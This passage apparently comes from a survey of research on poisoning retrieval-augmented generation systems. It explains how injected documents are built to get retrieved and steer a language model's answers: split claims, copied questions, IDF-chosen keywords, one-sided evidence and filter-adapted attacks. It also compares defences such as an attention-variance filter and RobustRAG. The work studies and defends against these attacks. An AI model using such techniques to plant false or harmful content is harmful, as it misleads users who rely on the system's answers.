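A split claim also fails if the retriever selects only one of its documents. If each had the 61.5% chance of retrieval that Korn measured for a natural false passage, and the two chances were independent, both would be retrieved only about 38% of the time. In the InceptionRAG tests, the material added at the beginning and end largely solved this problem. With the Contriever retriever, both documents reached the top ten for every question on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for 95% on MS MARCO. But the tests did not include a filter that looks for copied questions, and such a filter may catch documents that repeat a question's terms in this way.

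The language model also has to connect the two statements. On Natural Questions, InceptionRAG had an ASR of 88% with Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 46% with Llama-2-7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they are better at combining evidence. The models also differ in size, age and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. A more capable model might also notice that the conclusion contradicts the clean documents.

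Having the model read each document separately should stop a split claim, since neither document answers the question by itself. The *InceptionRAG* paper proposes such a defence, called HODOR, and reports that it works against the attack. Sparse document attention may not be enough, because the model can still combine the documents when it writes the answer. Complete separation would also make it harder to answer many HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from two clean documents in the same way.

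## Whether an influential document can stay undetected

An injected document can read like its neighbours, lie among them in embedding space, have no near copies, and still determine the answer. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues argue that its influence on the answer exposes it. If a few injected documents change an answer, they must influence the language model more than the clean ones do, and a defender may be able to measure that influence.

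### The argument from influence

The argument has five steps:

1. The attacker controls only a minority of the retrieved set.
2. The clean documents in the set agree on the correct answer, and at least two of them support it.
3. The attack succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's answer in spite of them.
4. The injected documents must therefore influence the answer far more than their number would suggest.
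5. Such uneven influence leaves a trace that a defender can look for.

Choudhary and colleagues state the first two steps as assumptions. They also assume that the defender can read a language model's attention weights and that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

Suppose the library's system retrieves ten documents about the Marrow Point lighthouse. Nine clean ones give 1874 as the opening year, and one injected document gives 1902. If the system answers 1902, one document has outweighed nine. Removing that document would presumably change the answer back to 1874, whereas removing any single clean document would change nothing. The third and fourth steps are therefore hard to dispute if the assumptions hold. The fifth needs experiments, because a defender has to find something measurable that correlates with influence.

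### A guessing game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth with a game like the ones cryptographers use to define secure encryption. A referee picks a question and runs the retriever twice, once on the clean corpus and once on the corpus with injected documents. The attacker knows the whole system and the corpus. The defender cannot see the corpus, but receives the question and the two retrieved sets in random order. The defender then has to say which set contains injected documents.

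A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's advantage is the distance from that rate:

advantage = | P(defender wins) − 1/2 |

A defender's advantage lies between 0 and 0.5. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage greater than τ. A defender is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0.

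Choudhary and colleagues built a defender that picks the set in which the model's attention is more unevenly spread. It won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. The attacks are therefore less stealthy than τ = 0.28 would require. It is unknown how much less stealthy they are, because a better defender might win more often.

The 78% counts only attacks that succeeded against an undefended system, but the game also includes failed ones. In one dataset, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded. If the defender could only guess on the rest, it would win 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 57% of all games, an advantage of 0.07. The real figure could be higher, because a failed attack may also draw unusual attention. Failed attacks do little harm, so the 78% is still more useful to an operator.

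The win rate ranged from 41% to 99% across 72 combinations of model, dataset, attack and version of the attention measure, and was below 50% in three of them. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it averaged only 62%. Between 6% and 11% of those attacks had succeeded, so each rate in that average is based on few questions.

The game is also easier than a real filter's task, because the defender sees a clean set for the same question. A deployed filter sees only one retrieved set and must use a threshold to decide whether something is wrong with it. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reports that a filter can usually score an injected document as more suspicious than a clean one and still miss most injected documents at its threshold. It tested a reimplementation of RAGuard, a filter that scores each document's content, on injected documents that began with a fixed prefix. When the prefix was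 removed, 93% of the documents were still retrieved. The filter's AUC, which is the chance that a random injected document scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The share of injected documents it missed at its threshold rose from 19% to 76%.

### How the attention filter works

When a language model writes a word of its answer, its attention weights show how much it draws on each earlier word. A model has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and Choudhary and colleagues average over all of them. They then add up the attention that the answer pays to the words of each document. For a document d in the retrieved set,

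score(d) = total attention from the answer's words to the α most-attended words of d

NPAS(d) = 100 × score(d) / (sum of the scores of all retrieved documents)

The normalised passage attention score (NPAS) is a document's percentage share of the attention. One version counts only the top 5 words and another the top 10, so that a long document does not score high merely because it is long. A third version counts all words.

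The attention-variance filter uses these shares as follows:

1. It sorts the retrieved documents by attention, because models attend slightly more to text near the end of the prompt.
2. It calculates each document's share and the variance of the shares.
3. If the variance is no higher than a threshold, it stops. Otherwise it removes the document with the largest share and repeats the calculation on the rest.
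4. It stops in any case once it has removed as many documents as the operator assumes the attacker could have injected.

The threshold is 26.2, the average variance for clean retrieved sets in one dataset plus one standard deviation.

With ten documents, the average share is always 10%. If one document takes 40% and the other nine share the rest equally, each of the nine gets 6.67%. The variance is then

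(30² + 9 × 3.33²) / 10 = 100

This is well above the threshold, so the filter removes the document. If the largest share is 20% and the other nine documents get 8.89% each, the variance is about 11 and the filter removes nothing. In general, when the other nine shares are equal, a largest share of s% gives a variance of (s − 10)²/9. A single document therefore crosses the threshold at about 25%, which is two and a half times an equal share.

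Attention is only a proxy for influence, and Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that attention weights show what caused an answer. OpenAI does not give access to GPT-4o's attention, so to test their filter with that model they calculated the scores with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. The filter still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in most cases. This suggests that part of the trace an influential document leaves is in the text itself, in words that match or imply the attacker's answer.

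Length may also contribute to detection. Choudhary and colleagues strengthened the PoisonedRAG documents by repeating the false passage within each one, which made them about twice as long as the clean documents. The all-words version of the measure won 82% of games on average against these documents, and the five-word version won 67%. Against documents that contained an instruction to the model and were no longer than clean ones, the all-words version won 81% and the five-word version 86%. The researchers conclude that length does not explain the filter's success. Length cannot explain how the filter detected the documents with instructions, but it probably helped with PoisonedRAG.

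### A defence with a guarantee

The filter's main competitor in these tests was RobustRAG (also called Certified Robust RAG), which has the model answer from each document separately. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024) designed it to limit how much any one document can affect the answer, without trying to find the injected one.

For a multiple-choice question, the system can combine the separate answers by counting votes. Suppose one of ten retrieved documents is injected, and of the nine clean ones, six lead the model to answer 1874, two lead it to answer 1902, and one gives no answer. The injected document can add only one vote, so 1902 gets at most three votes against six. Injected documents cannot change the winner, whatever they contain, if its lead among the clean documents is larger than the number of injected ones.

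Written answers are harder to count, because "1874" and "it opened in 1874" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without the documents. In the main settings, a keyword has to appear in at least a fifth of the answers that are not "I don't know". If all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so a false claim from one document is dropped. If only five do, one answer is enough and the false claim survives.

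Xiang and colleagues also calculated the share of questions that would still be answered correctly whatever the injected document said. With one injected document in ten, this certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a benchmark about recent news. It was 31% to 38% on the short-answer version and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. These are guaranteed minimums, and the keyword version answered 55% to 72% of the short-answer questions correctly against two actual attacks. The attention filter has no such guarantee, so its results apply only to the attacks tested.

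### How the two defences compare

Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter with Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. They used 100 questions per dataset and retrieved sets of ten documents, mostly from Google Search, then put one injected document directly into each set. The filter could remove at most one document. This limit matched the number injected, which a real operator would not know.

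The table averages the results over the five models and the two main attacks, PoisonedRAG and the instruction. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the share of correct answers with and without an attack. The filter's figures are for the all-words version.

| Defence | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA, short answer | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% / 44.4% / 61.4% | 32.5% / 41.3% / 66.0% | 22.5% / 41.4% / 60.0% |
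| Attention filter | 7.5% / 54.1% / 57.7% | 6.7% / 59.0% / 61.4% | 7.0% / 51.0% / 56.4% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 5.2% / 54.0% / 56.0% | 5.0% / 53.6% / 55.8% | 1.8% / 52.8% / 54.1% |

The filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than two-thirds on all three datasets, but lowered accuracy by four to five points when there was no attack. RobustRAG had a lower ASR throughout. Under attack, the filter gave clearly more correct answers on only one of the three datasets.

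*Through the Stealth Lens* reports averages that are more favourable to the filter, with ASRs of 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8%. These match the averages from taking the best of the three versions for each combination of model, attack and dataset, but an operator has to choose one version in advance.

RobustRAG also did much better in Xiang and colleagues' original tests than in Choudhary and colleagues' tests. With Mistral-7B on short-answer RealtimeQA and no attack, the keyword version answered 71% of questions correctly in the original tests and 56% in Choudhary and colleagues' tests. The undefended system scored similarly in both papers, at 69% and 72%. Under attack, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly in the original tests, against 54% to 55%, although the ASR was also higher in the original tests, at 15% against 6%. By the original figures, RobustRAG gave more correct answers than the filter on this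 dataset. Different settings and a stricter scoring rule may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

Researchers also disagree about RobustRAG's speed. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it needs ten times as much computation as an ordinary system, because the model runs once for each document. But each run is much shorter because it handles only one document. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as normal.

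An operator can also use the filter and the keyword method together. When Choudhary and colleagues applied the filter first and the keyword method to what was left, the attack success rate averaged 1.2% over 18 combinations.

The filter did less well against two injected documents in ten, in the InceptionRAG tests by Zhang and colleagues, where it appears as AVFilter.

### A fact that only one clean document states

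The second assumption requires at least two clean documents to support the right answer. If only one of the library's documents gives the opening year, a working system has to take the answer from it. That document might then receive 40% of the attention, as the injected document did in the earlier example. The variance would again be 100, and the filter would remove the only correct source.

The filter often removes clean documents. With two of the models, it removed a document from 24% of retrieved sets that had no injected document, and from 36% on Natural Questions. In successful attacks, it removed the injected document 86% of the time. If an attack would succeed on ten of every 1,000 questions, the filter would stop about nine of them and remove a clean document for about 238 of the other questions. That is too many false alarms for a person to check, but the filter can still be useful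 if it runs automatically, because most clean sets can lose one document without harm.

How much the filter lowers accuracy depends on how often the corpus repeats the same fact. A web search usually returns several pages with the same fact, whereas the Wikipedia passages in the Natural Questions corpus typically include only one correct passage per question. Without an attack, the five-word version of the filter lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia passages from 59% to 43% with Mistral-7B and from 46% to 34% with Llama 2, while GPT-4o lost nothing. With web results, accuracy fell by three points with Mistral-7B and eight with Llama 2.

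In the Wikipedia tests with Mistral-7B and Llama 2, the all-words version had exactly the same accuracy as the undefended system. This is hard to reconcile with the web tests, where the filter removed a document from more than a third of the clean Natural Questions sets.

The third step of the argument is also weaker when only one clean document gives the correct opening year and the others don't mention it, because the injected document then has to outweigh one document instead of nine. Choudhary and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind can determine which of two documents is correct and which is false without information from elsewhere.

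### When injected documents are the majority

The same limit applies to larger numbers. If most of the relevant documents support 1902, a careful human reader with no other information would also answer 1902. According to Xiang and colleagues, the clean documents that help answer the question have to outnumber the injected ones. If only two of ten retrieved documents are clean and useful, even two injected ones are too many. When five of ten retrieved documents were injected, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero.

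The attention filter also works less well against several influential documents, because they make one another look normal. For example, the injected documents in a set of ten might together take 80% of the attention, split equally among them.

| Injected documents | Share of attention for each | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 544 |
| 2 | 40% | 225 |
| 5 | 16% | 36 |
| 6 | 13.3% | 17 |

With six injected documents, the variance is below the threshold and the filter removes nothing, even though the attacker controls the answer. Real attacks became harder to stop at well below six. When four of ten documents were injected and the filter was allowed to remove four, PoisonedRAG had an average attack success rate of 33% on multiple-choice questions.

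The tipping point can also fall well below one half, depending on what the defence measures. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a consistency score that rates each retrieved document by how many of its words it shares with the others. The score began to favour injected documents once they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, whereas the researchers had expected this to happen at one half. For Natural Questions, they repeated the measurement on two separate halves of the questions and got 21% and 22%.

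Mohanty and colleagues explain that the deciding factor is how much of the shared vocabulary comes from injected documents, which can be a large part even when those documents are few. They had also proposed a formula for the tipping point, based on how much injected documents overlap with each other and how much genuine documents do, but rejected it because it predicted a value below 21% for MS MARCO and they measured 56%. An operator who uses such a score would therefore have to measure the tipping point for each corpus. One injected document in a retrieved set of five makes up 20%, which is almost at the tipping point for Natural Questions.

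Asking several models does not overcome the majority limit if they all read the same documents. TriShieldRAG asks three models from different companies each question and accepts an answer if at least two of them give it. In sets dominated by injected documents, the models' average agreement reached 96% while the attack success rate approached 99%. RobustRAG's votes are more independent because each comes from a different document.

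### A genuine correction

A correction also contradicts the majority. Suppose nine documents say the Marrow Point light was lit in 1874, and an archivist then finds the keeper's first logbook, which shows 1873, and adds a note to the collection. If the model follows the note over the nine older documents, the note will probably take an unusual share of the model's attention. The filter would then remove the note, and the system would go back to the old date. RobustRAG would discard the new date too, since only one document supports it.

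Nobody could tell the archivist's note from an injected document by its influence alone. The CorruptRAG attack exploits this resemblance by presenting the correct answer as outdated. It was also one of the harder attacks for the filter to stop, at least with Llama 2. On short-answer RealtimeQA, the all-words version of the filter lowered the attack's success rate from 63% to 39%, and the five-word version lowered it to 15%. On the multiple-choice questions, the all-words version did better, lowering the rate from 52% to 19%, while the five-word version lowered it to 40%. With Mistral-7B, the all-words version kept the rate at 8% or less.

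A system could use dates to favour newer documents, but an attacker can choose the date on a document. Xiang and colleagues exclude both dates and search rankings from their analysis for this reason.

Clean documents can disagree even without a new discovery. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) presents a defence that looks for contradictions between documents and relies on a majority that don't contradict one another. The paper says such a majority may not exist when a question is ambiguous or has several valid points of view, among other cases. It suggests that the system could then summarise each view or ask the user what they meant. Either response would keep the archivist's note in the answer, but it would also include an injected document's claims.

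### Attacks without a wrong answer

An attacker may want to change how an answer sounds, or which side it takes, without changing any facts. The filter finds words in a document that match the attacker's answer. If there is no such answer, attention may not concentrate on any particular words. Choudhary and colleagues exclude attacks on style from their claim and leave them to later work.

Experiments on one-sided evidence show how such an attack can work. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) took 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and added documents that argued for one side only. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after a review, judged all 252 to be one-sided but supported by their sources. A language model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

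The average score moved in the direction of the added documents. When these made up 18.9% of the argumentative documents on a topic, the average was +0.37 with supporting documents and −0.33 with opposing ones. At 6.4%, the averages were still +0.12 and −0.13. The main model, Claude Opus 4.8, was the same for supporting and opposing documents, so its own leanings cannot explain the gap between the averages. Four models from other companies also shifted in both directions, though one, Gemma 4, moved only slightly towards the opposing side.

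Almost every step of the influence argument fails here. The clean documents disagree, so there is no consensus to override. No single document has to dominate either, because if four of the five documents in the prompt support the same side, the answer can draw evenly on all five and still lean that way. Fact-checking would not help, since the documents are accurate.

Yang and colleagues propose a defence that balances the documents given to the model and does not try to find injected ones. A small classifier labels each candidate document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system passes on two supporting, two opposing and one neutral. It also instructs the model to weigh both sides. At the 18.9% level, this brought both average scores, +0.37 and −0.33, to about +0.02. Most of the improvement came from the choice of documents.

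A fixed quota works for questions that really are in dispute. For a settled fact, such as the year a lighthouse opened, it would give a false date as many places as the true one.

### A trace that exists and a trace that can be found

Even if all its assumptions hold, the argument shows only that an influential document must differ from the others in some way, not that a defender can find the difference in a reasonable time. This distinction matters because stealth is defined only against efficient defenders. Similarly, an encrypted message usually contains all the information needed to identify the original, but nobody without the key can extract it in practice.

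The most direct way to measure influence is to remove documents and see whether the answer changes. Testing ten documents for a single injected one takes ten extra runs of the model. If several injected documents support one another, removing only one may have no effect, so the defender has to try combinations. Trying every way to remove up to four documents from ten is slow but possible, since there are 385, but there are about 2.4 million ways to remove up to five from fifty. Even if the answer changes, the defender learns only that the removed documents mattered, and still has to decide which of the two answers was right.

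*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) makes such a test practical by running it only after a user or a monitor reports a bad answer. The system records the documents behind each answer. After a report, it narrows the search to suspicious stretches of text, masks them and asks the model the question again. If the bad answer disappears, it probably depended on the masked text. The method doesn't need access to the model's attention, so it also works with models available only through an API. It helps an operator clean up the corpus, but only after the first user has received the wrong answer.

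Attention is much easier to measure during normal use, but an attacker can reduce the attention a document receives while the document still influences the answer. In tests on 20 questions per dataset, attacks adapted to the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, though they needed full access to the system and typically hours of computation for each document. Documents can therefore sometimes change the answer without leaving the trace this filter looks for. They may leave other traces in the model's internal calculations, which a different defender could use.

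Choudhary and colleagues believe that the conflict between influence and stealth is fundamental. They leave open whether an attacker could build documents whose influence is detectable in principle but which no efficient method can find. Such an attack could be stealthy by their definition even though their argument correctly shows that a trace exists.

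## How the clean corpus changes what stands out

A filter that looks for unusual documents usually compares each one with the rest of the corpus. A paragraph on getting past a company's login system would stand out in an encyclopedia but not in a forum for security professionals, which holds thousands like it. An injected document also has to compete with the clean documents in the corpus for a place in the retrieved set, and the size of the corpus affects how many false alarms a filter raises. An attack or a filter that works on one corpus may therefore fail on another.

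### Rare words and ordinary words

A simple measure of how unusual a word is in a corpus is its inverse document frequency (IDF):

IDF(w) = log(N / n)

where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word w. Suppose the word "bypass" occurs in 50 of 100,000 encyclopedia articles and in 5,000 of 70,000 forum posts. With natural logarithms, its IDF is 7.6 in the encyclopedia and 2.6 in the forum. A filter that averages the IDF of a document's words might flag a text full of security terms in the encyclopedia and pass the same text in the forum.

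Thornton compared two such corpora: 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer forum, and 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. The table gives the best F1 score of four detectors on each. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are injected, with recall, the share of injected documents that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

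A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword anomaly | Rare words (high average IDF) | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Semantic drift | Distance from the centre of the corpus | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Query pattern | Retrieval mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Clustering | Documents that the retriever keeps returning together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

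All four detectors did much worse on the forum, though the query-pattern detector held up best. It measures the share of a document's retrievals that come from sensitive questions, such as how to get past a login, and doesn't use the document's words. But the operator has to label questions as sensitive or harmless in advance. On a security forum, clean posts about attacks probably also come up mainly for sensitive questions, which may explain this detector's lower score there.

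The size of these gaps is doubtful. Thornton reports that the keyword detector caught 66.7% of the injected documents at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or 68 false alarms on the forum. If it caught two of only three injected documents, its F1 score would be 0.055, more than five times the "best" score in the table. With more injected documents, the score would be higher.

Thornton also converts false-positive rates into alerts per day, with 6.8 for the forum and 9.7 for Wikipedia at a rate of 0.01%. These figures are the size of each corpus multiplied by the rate, so they are the number of false alarms from checking every document once. The daily number would depend on how many documents arrive or how many questions people ask.

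### Stealth against harmless questions

The attacks in these tests inject documents in pairs. One document is mostly legitimate text that links ordinary topics to the attacker's subject, and the other contains harmful instructions. The targeted questions ask for something dangerous, so the attacker wants the system to give harmful advice rather than a wrong fact.

Thornton scored most of the attacks on retrieval alone, using three measures. Joint retrieval means that both documents reach the retrieved set for the targeted question. Stealth means that the documents come up for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless questions. Overall success requires both joint retrieval and stealth. The stealth measure doesn't test whether a document would pass a filter, and a document that the retriever never selects for any question counts as perfectly stealthy.

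The table gives the results for dense retrieval.

| Test | Size of retrieved set | Joint retrieval | Stealth | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, pilot | 10 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Wikipedia, pilot | 10 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Forum, main test | 5 | 19 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Wikipedia, larger test | 5 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

On the forum, an attacker could rarely get both joint retrieval and stealth. Of the 19 pairs that reached the retrieved set in the main test, 16 came up too often for harmless questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Thornton gives the stealth figure for this test as 24 of 50, but the overall result is the same. The pilot covered only three scenarios, with three attempts at each, and the outcome depended mostly on the scenario. The three pairs about stealing data all reached the retrieved set but weren't stealthy, and the three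 about getting past a login were stealthy but didn't reach it.

On Wikipedia, every pair reached the retrieved set, but none was stealthy. Thornton concludes that "the corpus itself is the defense", because security terms are so unusual in an encyclopedia that the retriever returns the injected documents for any question containing a related word.

That conclusion depends on the definition of success. By the retrieval condition that most poisoning research uses, Wikipedia was the easier target, because all 25 pairs were retrieved for the targeted question. They failed only because they were also retrieved for harmless questions. Those extra retrievals would help a defender who monitors which documents the system retrieves, but they would not protect the person who asks the targeted question.

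The 25-run test also used a sample of 2,000 articles, about one in 48 of the full Wikipedia corpus. If 200 articles in the full corpus outranked an injected document, only about four of them would be in a random sample, and the document would still make the top five. With so few articles to outrank it, an injected document can be retrieved for harmless questions to which it is barely relevant. On average, the injected documents were retrieved for 92% to 100% of the harmless questions in this test, compared with 50% to 70% in the pilot.

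The pilot rates were still far above the 30% limit, so the small sample probably does not explain the whole result. But even the full Wikipedia corpus may have few articles on company login systems. If security terms are rare in a corpus, few clean documents can compete on questions about security. This lack of competition could explain why stealth failed, even if unusual vocabulary has no special effect.

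A third corpus, with 156,777 documents from a network security company, offers weaker evidence. Documents that Thornton had tuned for other corpora failed in all three scenarios, while documents tuned for this system ranked first or second in each. However, the company's system also used a different embedding model, and the scenarios were about the company's own products, so the test cannot separate the effects of the corpus, the model and the questions. Three scenarios are also too few to estimate a success rate.

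In a separate test of the answers, Thornton put both documents directly into the retrieved set alongside five clean ones. The models gave the harmful instructions in anywhere from 7 of 15 scenarios (GPT-5.3) to 14 of 15 (Llama 4). With only the mostly legitimate document, no model gave them. The success rates in the table above therefore do not show how often a real system would give harmful advice.

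### Competition and corpus size

The probability of meeting a stronger competitor rises quickly with the size of the corpus. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, derive this for a relevant document that irrelevant ones might outrank. The same arithmetic applies to an injected document. If each of n other documents has an independent probability p of outranking it, the probability that at least one does so is

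1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in 100,000, this is 2% among 2,000 documents and 62% among 96,561.

Real embeddings are not independent, so Reimers and Gurevych also measured the effect on MS MARCO. As they enlarged the collection from 10,000 passages to 8.8 million, their best dense retriever's score for ranking the right passage near the top fell from 0.91 to 0.29, and BM25's fell from 0.80 to 0.18. They warn that results from a small collection do not carry over to a large one. *As We May Search* (2026), which used a different ranking score, found a gentler decline over a smaller range, with dense retrieval falling from 0.990 with 1,000 documents to 0.910 with 100,000.

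Qian tested the SilentRetrieval attack on corpora from 100,000 to 21 million passages.

| Corpus size | Injected share | Document in top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

Making the corpus 210 times as large lowered the retrieval rate by only 12 percentage points but lowered the ASR by 18. Dividing the ASR by the retrieval rate suggests that a retrieved document changed the answer about 69% of the time in the smallest corpus and 56% in the largest. Qian suggests that better clean documents weaken the injected one's influence. Its rank may also matter, because the language model received only the top five documents in the standard setting. A document that slipped from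 fourth to eighth place would still count as a top-ten result but would not reach the model.

Competing passages that are relevant to the question matter much more than corpus size. Qian enlarged the corpus mainly with a general sample of Wikipedia, most of which would have been irrelevant to a given question. In their benchmark of poisoning attacks, Zhang and colleagues instead added correct passages, which sharply weakened black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the smaller of their two additions lowered that attack's ASR from 81% to 20%.

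The effect also depends on the attack. On the enlarged Natural Questions corpus, the ASR of CorruptRAG-AK, which a language model refines, fell from 88% to 50%. The ASR of the simpler CorruptRAG-AS fell from 89% to 14%. Adding correct documents can therefore work as a defence, but the operator has to know which subjects need them. An attacker may do best on a subject that the corpus barely covers, such as the opening of a minor lighthouse.

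Fast search can also weaken the clean evidence that competes with an injected document. Large systems often use an approximate index, which saves time by skipping most of the corpus but misses some of the best matches. At the fastest setting Mohanty and colleagues tried, the index found only 72% of the true top five passages. They estimate that this would raise a single injected document's share of the evidence from 20% to 26%, above the 21% tipping point for their consistency score on Natural Questions. They assume that nothing replaces the missed passages, but an index would normally return less relevant ones instead. The true effect on the score is therefore uncertain, although the setting does remove good clean evidence.

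### Hybrid retrieval as a defence

In Thornton's main test, hybrid retrieval reduced joint retrieval from 38% to zero. The system rescaled the dense and sparse scores for each question to run from 0 to 1, then mixed them with a weight α on the dense score. Suppose an injected document has a dense score of 1 but shares few words with the question and has a sparse score of 0.1, while a clean document scores 0.8 and 0.9. With α = 0.7,

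injected: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73
clean: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

The clean document ranks first, although dense search alone would have ranked the injected one first. All 50 attacks used text optimized only for its embedding, and all failed at each of the three weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). Adding keywords afterwards also failed in all 25 combinations of weight and keyword density.

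An attacker who tuned the documents for both kinds of search at once did much better.

| Attack and search method | Documents in corpus | Joint retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for dense search, against dense search | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Tuned for dense search, against hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned for both, against hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton compares the 20–44% with the original 38% and concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks much harder. But the 38% is a joint retrieval rate, while the 20–44% is an overall success rate. On either measure, the attack tuned for both parts of hybrid retrieval did better against it than the original attack did against dense search. The smaller corpus may explain some of this, because 2,000 documents are only 3% of the forum. Without a test of both attacks on the same corpus, it is impossible to tell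 how much hybrid retrieval protects against an attacker who expects it.

The results also do not support the advice to keep α at 0.5 or below. The simpler attack failed at all three values tested. The attack tuned for both kinds of search succeeded in 5 of 25 trials at α = 0.7, 9 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.3. At a lower α, the system relies more on shared words, so it ranks documents that repeat the question's words higher.

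Other experiments found a smaller benefit from sparse or hybrid retrieval:

- Hybrid retrieval lowered the share of SilentRetrieval documents in the top ten from 84.6% to 79.2%, and the ASR from 57.5% to 52.3%, in Qian's tests.
- BM25 lowered the ASR of an attack designed to get past rerankers from 72.2% to 48.6% on Natural Questions, but only from 72.8% to 67.6% on HotpotQA, as Yang and colleagues found.
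- *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compared BM25 with dense retrieval on 55 questions. Attacks tended to rank higher under dense retrieval, but nearly all of the difference came from one type of attack.

BM25 did better in *RAGuard* (2026), where the attacker used a language model to change the meaning of documents while keeping most of their keywords. The attack success rate was zero when 5% to 20% of the corpus was poisoned and 1.1% at 30%, compared with 3% to 10% for ordinary dense retrievers. According to the paper, such rewriting hardly affects keyword ranking, so the altered documents gained no advantage.

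Words shared with the question probably account for much of the difference between these results. SilentRetrieval alters clean passages that already rank well, so its documents are likely to contain many of the question's words. Nothing in Thornton's first attack favored including them. A document that repeats the full question contains all of them. When Sung and colleagues injected a single such document, it reached the top ten of their hybrid system for every question on one benchmark and 89% of questions on the other. Hybrid retrieval therefore helps against attacks tuned only for embeddings, but it does little against copying the question, which is one of the simplest attacks.

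### What the attacker knows about the corpus

An attacker may know only some of the words that a user's question is likely to contain. Sparse retrieval gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, so a word's weight depends on the collection. "Marrow" would be rare in a general encyclopedia, but half the documents in the library's local-history collection might mention Marrow Point. An attacker who knows how common each word is in the corpus can choose the words that will raise a document's rank the most.

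Sung and colleagues compared attackers with and without this knowledge. Both added two or four words from the question to each injected document. The informed attacker chose the words with the highest IDF in the clean corpus, while the uninformed one chose at random. The tests used SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). The hybrid system combined the rankings from BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives embeddings from patterns of word use.

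The next table shows how often the uninformed attacker got at least one of five injected documents into the top ten. The percentages in brackets are the average share of the question's usable words that the attacker had.

| Questions | Average number of usable words | Two random words | Four random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 50.7% (28%) | 94.0% (55%) |
| SciFact, 162 long ones | 10.6 | 39.5% (20%) | 89.5% (40%) |
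| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 84.8% (81%) | 90.1% (97%) |

Sung and colleagues conclude that the attacker does not need to know the corpus statistics. The best evidence comes from the long SciFact questions, where two random words made up a fifth of the question and still worked about 40% of the time. The high rates on NFCorpus are weak evidence about partial knowledge of the question, because two words were often the whole question.

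These corpora are very small, and an attacker limited to a few words would face far more competition among millions of documents. Knowing the corpus may also matter more in a larger collection, because common words would match many more clean documents.

### How many questions the attacker targets

Sung and colleagues also varied how many questions were attacked at once. They injected either five documents for only the question being tested or five for every question in the benchmark. Each injected document consisted of the full question and some added text. The results below are for the hybrid system.

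| Corpus and attack | Injected share of corpus | Search quality (nDCG) | Injected documents in top ten | Questions with relevant clean evidence in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, no attack | 0% | 0.465 | 0 | 66.3% |
| SciFact, one question | 0.10% | 0.183 | 5.0 | 54.7% |
| SciFact, all questions | 22.45% | 0.138 | 6.3 | 41.0% |
| NFCorpus, no attack | 0% | 0.267 | 0 | 62.2% |
| NFCorpus, one question | 0.14% | 0.160 | 4.2 | 55.1% |
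| NFCorpus, all questions | 30.77% | 0.138 | 6.2 | 52.0% |

Most of the loss in search quality came from the first five injected documents. Targeting every SciFact question took 300 times as many but caused only a modest further decline. Two experiments with very different poisoning ratios may therefore test almost equally severe attacks.

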